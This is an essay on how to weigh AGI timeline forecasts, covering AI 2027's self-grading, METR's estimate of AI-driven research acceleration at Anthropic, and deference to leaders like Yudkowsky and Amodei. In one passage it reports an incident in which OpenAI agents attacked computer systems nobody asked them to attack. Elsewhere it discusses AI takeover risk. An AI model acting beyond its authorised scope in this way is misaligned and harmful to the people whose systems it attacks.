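Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. The authors included many specific predictions so that people could check them, and in early 2026 they checked the ones for 2025 themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

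The scenario AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the authors combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as the scenario predicted, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors also graded their own work, and they judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, including one they admit was already true when they published the scenario. Still, few people who write about the future of AI have published a grade of their own predictions, and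 this one was unflattering.

They then used the grade to revise their dates. At 65% of the original pace, AI would go from automating all coding to vastly surpassing people between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than within 2027. They also expected computing power to grow more slowly, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

By November they thought this was too late. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI's acceleration of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. However, METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the comparison covers only one of the scenario's many predictions. Lifland and colleagues say they published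 quickly and may have made errors, but they think it very unlikely that any would change their main conclusions.

So within a year the same people concluded first that they had expected too much progress, and then too little. The reversal might be a sign of good forecasting, since people who respond honestly to evidence should sometimes revise their views in both directions. It also shows how sensitive a forecast date can be to a single uncertain estimate.

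### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Forecasters use different milestones, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from this. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", which they define as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" goes further, since a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The panel's definition of AGI is much broader than either:

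| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median in mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that can transform the world | Median in 2038 |
| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI system can outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median in 2050 |
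| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same as for the panel of experts | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median in 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |

Lifland's 2027 forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which need not be able to do the work of a lawyer or an architect, while the panel's 2050 forecast is for its version of AGI. So the 23 years between the dates don't measure how much they disagree. Someone could consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and the panel's AGI several years later, though most people who expect the first so soon also think it would quickly lead to the second.

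The panel's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The medians of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100. On the same condition, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Someone who held all of the panel's median views, including an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, would therefore give it only a 20% chance by 2039 and wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

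Strictly, these are forecasts of whether most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a mistake with another of the panel's questions. The Institute had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, then reported the average share as the probability that the description would be right. But an expert can be certain that 23% of the panel will choose a description without giving it a 23% chance of being right. The Institute later corrected its wording.

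Forecasters can disagree even about the same milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, while Lifland and colleagues think it more likely than not. Mowshowitz agrees that people should move towards earlier dates, but complains that they should have done so months before METR's report, because the AI companies had already been describing a similar pace. He also worries that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date when it is only a serious possibility. Because so many forecasters were reacting to the same report, their agreement on earlier dates is weaker evidence than it looks.

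*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it examined had moved to earlier dates in recent years. It judged AGI before 2030 to be within the range of expert opinion, but considered none of the groups especially reliable. On the panel's definition of AGI, the researcher's estimate of 10% by the end of 2031 would be close to the typical expert's. If she meant a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would be far below the estimates of the forecasters who study that milestone most closely.

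### Does accuracy about benchmarks carry over to AGI?

There is only weak evidence that people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast AGI well. With stronger evidence, the researcher could judge how far to trust the leader's 80% by checking his short-term predictions. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate on the resolved questions didn't lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks to humanity, including those from AI. The researcher therefore can't simply adopt the view of the best short-term forecasters, because they don't share one. Short-term skill may still be a sign of long-term skill, but nobody yet knows which of the long-term views is right.

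The survey of 421 forecasters gave a similar result. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Erdil, for example, has argued that AGI is decades away, partly because he thinks high scores mean less than people such as Lifland believe.

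Even those who rely heavily on METR's measure don't know what score would amount to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of the method and say that perhaps no finite score would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the required task length from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. If the task length AI can manage doubles every four months, as he assumed, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

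How much an expert should change her AGI forecast after a surprising benchmark result depends on why it surprised her. Suppose that at the end of 2025 she expected a certain score in five years and AGI 20 years after that, in 2050. The score arrives after only one year. If she decides she misjudged this one benchmark, she should still expect AGI 20 years after the score, in 2046. If she decides all AI progress is five times as fast as she thought, the remaining 20 years shrink to four, and she should expect AGI in 2030. She can't tell from the benchmark which is right. Revenue helps a little, because it measures whether people find AI useful enough to pay for. Forecasters underestimated it too, which is some evidence that rapid progress isn't limited to test scores.

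Updating on a run of surprises also risks counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the researcher thinks a high benchmark score next year has a 70% chance if AGI is coming by the end of 2031 and a 50% chance if it isn't. If the score is high, her credence that AGI will arrive by then should rise from 10% to about 13%. Ten such results would raise it to 76% if they were independent, but if they all come from the same improvement in AI systems, it should stay much closer to 13%.

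Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes two explanations for forecasters' misses on AI from 2022 to 2026. Some forecasting experts think the misses were one big correlated failure. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be wrong about things they were 95% sure of, and if AI capabilities rise together, many of those errors will come at once. On this view, forecasters needn't change their methods. Others think AI is an anomaly. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and make small adjustments, which fails if something unprecedented is happening. On AI, Tetlock's hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, such as that larger models will keep getting better, may so far have been more reliable than his foxes.

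AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they have also underestimated AI progress. One failure the blog lists is from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

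Some critics go further and argue that forecasting research can't support forecasts of AGI at all. Researchers have mostly tested short-term questions with clear answers, because testing long-term forecasts can take decades. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions found that the probabilities forecast on four platforms generally matched how often the events happened. But those forecasts looked only hours to years ahead, and they were biased in some of the most consequential areas. AGI is further away, has no past cases to learn from, and may arrive without everyone agreeing that it has. If it doesn't arrive in the next decade, people who gave it a 2%, 20% or even 60% chance could all claim to have been reasonable.

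The critics are right that superforecasters' success at predicting elections doesn't show that anyone can predict AGI. But that means forecasting research can't support the researcher's 10% any more than the leader's 80%, and both of them still have to make plans. People can also test a view of AGI by what it implies about the next few years, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did. That works only if people who disagree about AGI expect different things in the meantime, and over one year they often don't.

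The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, which will allow a longer test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts at 9%, though only five of those experts answered. If he has affirmed it, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the result will hardly show which group forecast better, because the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability the experts did.

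## Does a leader's estimate deserve more weight than other informed people's?

Since accuracy on short-term questions doesn't identify the best forecasters of AGI, many people defer to prominent people instead. Leaders in AI tend to be prominent because they set out the main ideas of a field, as Yudkowsky did for the study of AI risk, or because they run a laboratory that builds the systems, as Amodei does at Anthropic. The founder of a field has often thought about the question for longer than anyone else, which is mainly a reason to study the founder's ideas. The head of a laboratory has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, which is mainly a reason to believe what he reports about current systems. Neither advantage does much to support a particular probability for 2031.

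### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that this estimate deserved no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He criticised Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, but recommended reading his arguments and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him.

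The clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. He also seems to have played a large part in the team's effort to develop a new programming language for it.

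Another example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a few programmers in a basement who use a deep insight to create an AI that can rewrite its own code. The AI would need little computing power and would soon transform the world. Hanson thought that computing power and data mattered more. Yudkowsky argued, among other things, that the design of a mind can't be very complicated because a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel replied that a short program might be enough in principle, but a lack of computing power could still hold developers back.

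Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had been too confident in the case for AI risk itself. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s. The main arguments at that time relied on the assumption that AI would improve very suddenly, and Garfinkel thinks nobody had justified that assumption well enough to support such a high number.

### Are the examples representative?

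Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. This matters a lot because a list of failures leaves out the number of successes. Someone with four failures could have been right about 46 of 50 bold predictions (92%) or 2 of 6 (33%). Garfinkel hoped the selection was fair because people already respected Yudkowsky highly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. That may justify publishing the list, but readers still can't use it to estimate how often Yudkowsky was right.

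After a long discussion, Garfinkel also conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He had acknowledged two reasons to give him extra weight, Yudkowsky's years of thought and his role in developing the arguments, but had hardly tried to weigh them against the failures. Garfinkel wished he had explained that his examples were those that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists. He would also have qualified or dropped the example about "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave, because commenters had pointed out a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

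Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One critic had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay, which anyone might have written. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age found an organisation because of such a forecast and spend years working on it, and that the forecast closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. This is a good reply, because predictions that shape someone's career are better evidence of how they think than passing remarks are. But there are only a few such predictions, and Yudkowsky was very young when he made the two that have clearly failed. They are a reason to doubt a probability near 100%, but they aren't enough to work out how far to lower it.

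### Original ideas and accurate probabilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He thinks that anyone who breaks new ground will get some big things wrong, and that many people have made fewer big mistakes only because they never made a big claim. In his view, leaders are most useful for helping others decide which ideas and arguments to take seriously, since there are far more possible ideas than anyone can examine. Yudkowsky does very well by that standard, because much of the community around him has moved towards his concerns.

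Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without being unusually accurate. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. In his later reflections he compared Yudkowsky to the first person to take seriously the theory that covid came from a laboratory, who may deserve credit for originality but isn't necessarily the best judge of whether the theory is true. People who arrive early at an idea sometimes do so because they are too confident, and they may become attached to it. Someone who first dismissed the idea and later accepted it has at least shown that they can change their mind.

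Garfinkel's distinction seems right for the researcher deciding what to make of a leader's 80%. If the leader was the first to see that larger models would keep improving, she should listen carefully when he names the next thing to watch. But his having seen it first is much weaker evidence that 80% is a better estimate than 50%.

Ngo accepts that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he would rather correct for this than ignore him. He takes an organisation whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's claims. Yudkowsky might be 90% confident of them, while Ngo is 10% confident. Ngo halves the 90% to allow for overconfidence, gives the result a weight of 30%, and gives his own view the other 70%:

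0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would on Ngo's view alone. He thinks a factor of two should rarely change a decision about funding AI safety work, because the other uncertainties are so large.

The right correction for the leader's overconfidence is hard to know. Halving his 80% gives 40%. But the researcher could equally treat him as having counted the evidence twice and take the square root of his odds, which changes 4 to 1 into 2 to 1, or 67%. To choose between these corrections, she would need to know how often his past predictions came true at each level of confidence, and she can't learn that from a handful of selected failures.

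Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo that credences can greatly affect decisions. If Yudkowsky is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, then on his view, work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000. Shah put the risk from AI below 50%, so on his view such work keeps more than half its value.

If people defer only partly, much of this difference can disappear, depending on how they combine the estimates. Suppose a funder starts from a 50% chance that humanity survives AI and gives Yudkowsky's 0.01% a weight of 30%. The weighted average is 35%, so pandemic work loses less than a third of its value. But if the funder takes a weighted geometric mean of the odds, the chance of survival falls to about 6%, and the work loses nearly nine tenths of its value. The choice of rule matters much more when one estimate is near 0% or 100%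 than when the estimates are 80% and 10%.

Ngo's better point is that a leader's beliefs are connected. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is very high, but he also seems to think that most current work on it is useless. A funder who adopted only the first opinion might spend heavily on projects that Yudkowsky would consider worthless. Similarly, if the researcher adopts the leader's date for AGI, she should find out what kind of AGI he expects and what he thinks must happen first.

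### How the disputed predictions look in late 2026

The forecasts with dates failed. Nanotechnology had not wiped out humanity by 2010, and Yudkowsky's team had not built AGI by then or by 2020. His forecast about computing power looks wrong too. Large companies build the most capable systems using enormous amounts of computing power and data, much as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. But Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down human knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel considers a clear dead end.

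Another part of the 2008 picture looks more plausible than it did when Garfinkel wrote. Yudkowsky expected AI to speed up its own development, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that this is probably happening. METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute caused the speed-up. That gives little support to the idea of programmers in a basement, since a company can use enormous amounts of computing power without increasing its use any faster than before.

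The speed-up is also far milder than the one Yudkowsky described. Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, and its researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. The sudden jump he expected may still come. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but that METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

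Yudkowsky's main claim, that AI will kill everyone, can't be tested yet, and no one could confirm it afterwards if it were true. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Such incidents support Ngo's view that Yudkowsky's ideas deserved attention. They are weaker evidence for a probability near 100%, because people who put the risk at 5% could also have expected some of them.

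### The best strategist, and still too much deference

Someone can think highly of a leader and still regret deferring to him. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, but thinks that people who deferred to him put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had first said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

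In November 2025 Wei Dai, who also writes about decision theory and AI risk, questioned this in the comments. He found it strange to call Yudkowsky the best strategist, given what he saw as several strategic mistakes:

- Yudkowsky aimed to solve the problem by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI.
- He thought a small team could win that race even while taking the extra care that safety requires.
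- He expected progress on hard problems, including decision theory, to come much faster than it did.
- He concentrated on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, and neglected others.
- He wrote in a very confident style and didn't push back when people deferred to him too much.

Dai says that at the time these seemed like obvious mistakes and he argued against them. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had mistaken one skill for the other. Benson-Tilsen replied that explaining the background so well is strong evidence of strategic ability. He also thinks a person can be the best and still receive too much deference.

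He is right that these are compatible. Suppose a leader is right about 60% of big yes-or-no questions of strategy, and nine other informed people are each right about 55%. If the nine make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 62% of the time, so the leader is more reliable than any one of them but slightly less reliable than their majority. If they all adopt his opinion, their majority will be right only 60% of the time, though it will still look like the agreement of nine separate opinions.

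Dai then asked whether the deference came from age, a natural wish to defer to someone, or Benson-Tilsen's past work for an organisation that Yudkowsky founded. Benson-Tilsen said he had seen the salary as more of an obligation *not* to defer, but he agreed that people naturally want to stay in step with their group. He also said that each question on Dai's list could take a whole career, and that a newcomer can only choose which ones to stop deferring on first.

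None of those causes depends on whether Yudkowsky was right. People who are young, new to a field and eager to belong would probably have deferred to whoever led it. So the researcher shouldn't treat a leader's large following as a sign of good judgement. Dai's objection also raises the possibility that people should have deferred to someone else, or to several people, instead of only deferring less.

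### What the head of a laboratory can see

Laboratory heads have a more straightforward claim to extra weight because they are partly what Hall called database experts. They see results months before anyone else. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had made one jump and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included, so an outsider who had carefully read every public result could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

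But the head of a laboratory isn't the only person with this evidence and may not be the best judge of it. Staff whose job is to measure progress know the same results in more detail. Impressions from inside can also be badly misleading. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. If the leader in the running example says that things feel much faster inside his laboratory, the researcher should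 ask what measurements support that.

A head start of a few months also helps less with predictions about the more distant future. If the leader sees new models half a year before the researcher does, he has a large advantage in predicting what companies will release next spring. He has a smaller advantage in predicting, in late 2026, what will happen by the end of 2031, because half a year is only a tenth of that period.

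Heads of AI labs rarely make forecasts that anyone can check. In January 2026, as Semafor reported, Amodei wrote that powerful, world-transforming AI could be two years away. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Both statements are about what could happen, so neither will be wrong if it doesn't. The leader's 80% is at least a number, so it will count somewhat against him if AGI doesn't arrive.

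### What the head of a laboratory stands to gain

AI companies benefit from excitement about fast progress, and when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. A leader who wants new laws also has a reason to make the danger sound close. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as a positioning statement as well as a warning.

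On the other hand, Amodei was asking AI companies, including his own, to slow down, which would normally make his warning more credible. But the warning also advertised the product. He published a second essay at the end of November, when Anthropic's shares were already publicly traded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This suggests that calling for caution needn't cost a company much, though one morning's trading doesn't show why Amodei wrote the essay.

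What a leader gives up is more informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks AI companies should stop entirely and finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain before the most dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

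Anthropic also said it would delay the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is probably a bigger sacrifice, so it is better evidence that Amodei means what he says. But a person can make sacrifices for a false belief. Yudkowsky, for example, devoted years of work to his forecast about nanotechnology.

People who have left a laboratory have seen some of the same evidence as its leader and may have less to gain. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, left shortly before the September essay and warned that AI companies were racing towards machines much smarter than people. Their warnings support Amodei's only slightly, because people who resign over a danger already think it is serious. Two resignations are therefore weak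 evidence of what most of their colleagues believe.

### Did Amodei contradict his own company?

In his 12 September essay, Amodei made a claim that others could check. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

Anthropic's technical documents from the same month make much more moderate claims. Companies publish a system card with each new model to report how they tested it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI.

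The statements don't strictly conflict, because Amodei gave no figure and progress can be drastically faster without being twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 5.5 card itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card also set a demanding test, requiring a doubling that lasted and was caused entirely by AI. METR's later estimates fall just short of this. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was, and both Amodei and the card could be right.

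They would still give a reader very different impressions, perhaps because they were written for different purposes. Amodei was arguing for a slowdown. The card was reporting on a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, and a company may prefer not to find that it has crossed one. METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic was close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

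The Opus 5.5 card also cited outside testing that agreed with it, but such agreement is stronger evidence when the tester has seen what the company has seen. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days, mainly through the same kind of connection that customers use. For the November assessment, by contrast, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 people.

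On the whole, METR's assessment supports Amodei, whereas outside experts had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Someone who gave Amodei's word some extra weight in September would therefore have moved their own estimate in the right direction.

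But METR confirmed less than Amodei claimed. It measured the speed-up from October 2025, not from the summer, and thinks other causes played a large part at first. Amodei was also writing about AI in general, whereas METR studied one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. It adds that Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Infobae mentions METR's caution that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement.

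Readers also can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic was allowed to remove any private information from the report and removed most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Amodei, which is still an improvement because METR took no payment for the work and has no shares to sell.

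### From a faster pace to a date for AGI

Suppose the leader in the running example heads a laboratory, and independent evaluators confirm that progress there has doubled in speed. The researcher should believe them, and can then work out how much this changes her forecast. If her 10% came from a constant chance of about 2.1% a year, with no allowance for a speed-up, she should now count the next five years as ten years at the old pace. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2031 rises to 19%. If the speed-up were 1.3 times, METR's lower figure, her probability would rise to 13%, and if it were 3 times, to 27%.

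She has then accepted everything the leader's private evidence shows about the pace and is still far below 80%. They still disagree about distance, meaning how many years of progress at the old pace separate current systems from AGI. At double that pace, a distance of 10 years would bring AGI in late 2031, and a distance of 20 years would bring it in late 2036. The pace could also keep rising, which would make both dates earlier. The leader may learn something about the distance from unreleased models, since he can see which abilities they still lack. But the distance also depends on what counts as AGI and on whether high scores turn into useful work, and he has no special knowledge of either. To move her most of the way to 80%, he has to explain why he thinks so little distance is left.

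## What happens to a research community when most members defer?

The researcher may hear from twenty colleagues who also think AGI will probably arrive by the end of 2031. If they all took that view from the leader, their agreement adds almost nothing to his own opinion, as with the followers of Goldman's guru, though it looks like strong evidence. The community can become less accurate and more sure of itself even when each member has a good reason to defer.

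### How an information cascade forms

In an information cascade, people choose one after another, and at some point it becomes reasonable for each new person to copy the earlier choices, whatever their own evidence suggests. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed in 1992 that this can happen to rational people.

Suppose one urn holds two red balls and one blue, and another holds two blue balls and one red. Someone chooses an urn by coin toss and hides it from view. People then take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and saying aloud which urn they think it is. Each person hears the earlier guesses but doesn't see which balls the others drew.

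1. The first person draws red. The odds are now 2 to 1 that it is the red urn, so she says "red".
2. The second person also draws red. He can tell that the first ball was red, so his odds are 4 to 1, and he says "red" too. If he had drawn blue, his odds would have been even, and we can assume he would have gone with his own ball.
3. The third person draws blue. She knows that the first two balls were red, so her own ball only brings the odds down from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. She says "red".
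4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "red" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess. He is in the same position as she was, and he says "red" as well.

Everyone after that also says "red", even if they all draw blue. The first two balls both point to the wrong urn 1 time in 9 and to the right one 4 times in 9. Otherwise the two balls differ in colour and cancel out, and the next two people start again. So one cascade in five is wrong, however many people take part. If 101 people had shown one another their balls instead, the majority colour would have identified the urn more than 99.9% of the time.

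*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested this with real people. Each participant privately saw a draw from a hidden urn, then publicly predicted which of two urns it came from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early predictions made copying rational. Some were reverse cascades, in which unrepresentative early draws started a run of wrong predictions that later draws didn't break. Participants earned money only for correct predictions, so a wish to fit in probably doesn't explain the result.

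The cascade depends on people announcing only a verdict. If the third person had given a probability, she would have said 67% after drawing blue and 89% after drawing red, so the fourth could have worked out which ball she drew. Forecasters who publish probabilities are therefore less likely to start a cascade than people who only say that AGI is coming "soon", or who show their views by choosing a project. But listeners can work out a forecaster's own evidence from her probability only if they know which opinions she had already taken into account.

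A cascade also rests on much less evidence than it seems to. After a hundred people have said "red", a newcomer who understands what happened should be only 80% confident that they are right, because only the first two guesses gave her any evidence. She would change her mind if three people showed her blue balls. If she mistook the guesses for a hundred independent judgements, she would be practically certain, and three blue balls would not change her mind.

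### Ten opinions and one source

The same mistake is possible when nobody speaks in order. Suppose ten colleagues tell the researcher that AGI by the end of 2031 is likely. She thinks that each of them, if working alone, would be twice as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. She starts at 10%, and where she ends up depends on how many of them worked it out separately:

| Independent sources behind the ten opinions | Her new credence |
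|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 99% |

If nine of the ten copied the tenth, she should be at 18%, as if she had met only that one person. The bottom row is too generous for any real group of AI researchers, because their evidence overlaps so much.

Copying also makes the group worse at answering questions. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* points out that philosophers who argue about whether it matters how many people hold a view have rarely estimated how much harm dependence does. The paper tries to estimate this with jury theorems, which are results about how often a majority vote is right.

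The harm can be much larger in a big group than in a small one. Suppose the leader is again right about 60% of yes-or-no questions, but there are now a hundred other people who are each right about 55%. If all 101 make up their own minds and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If ten of the hundred copy the leader, this falls to 76%. If twenty do, it falls to 63%, and if everyone does, to 60%. Yet each copier's own accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, so someone who cares only about her own record has a reason to copy, even though this makes the majority less accurate.

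### Can a copied opinion still count?

Lackey, who thinks of experts as advisers, also doubts that agreement is worthless when one person took the belief from another. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out her argument before replying to it. In the example, you are cheating in a logic exam and can see the answers of three friends who are equally good at logic. Anna disagrees with Beth and Chad, but you saw Chad copy from Beth, so you seem to have only one opinion on each side.

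Lackey thinks the value of Chad's agreement as evidence depends on how he copied Beth's answer. If he checked her working first, his agreement is some evidence that she made no mistake. If he checked only that she is good at logic, it is evidence of her skill, which helps if you weren't already sure of it. If he copied without thinking, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey's alternative explanation is that Chad isn't Beth's peer, because someone who would copy anyone, however unreliable, isn't forming beliefs rationally.

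A numerical example shows how Chad can vouch for Beth. You think Beth is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and right 50% of the time, so her answer is 70% likely to be correct. Chad knows her better than you do, and you expect him to copy her answer 80% of the time if she is good and 20% of the time if she is guessing. If he copies it, your confidence in the answer should rise to 82%.

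So Lackey is right that a copied opinion can count. But however many classmates vouch for Beth, they can't raise your confidence above 90%, because they only tell you about her, not about the problem. A few people who solved the problem independently could raise your confidence much higher.

Barnett replies with a case where everyone is equally rational and the number of people on each side still doesn't matter. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge it by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, while the millions judge it to be male. You should be about 50% confident that it is male, because once you know what one of the millions thinks, you know what they all think.

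He concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if learning the second would let you predict the first with certainty. This definition also explains what is right in Lackey's argument, since you couldn't have been sure that Chad would trust Beth. The definition is close to Mulligan's preferred rule, which is to respond to the difference between what someone says and what you expected them to say.

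The researcher can apply this test to her colleagues. She could have predicted that a new employee in the leader's laboratory would agree with him, so that agreement should hardly change her view. Her view should change more if a long-standing critic goes through the leader's reasons and is persuaded, because she couldn't have predicted that.

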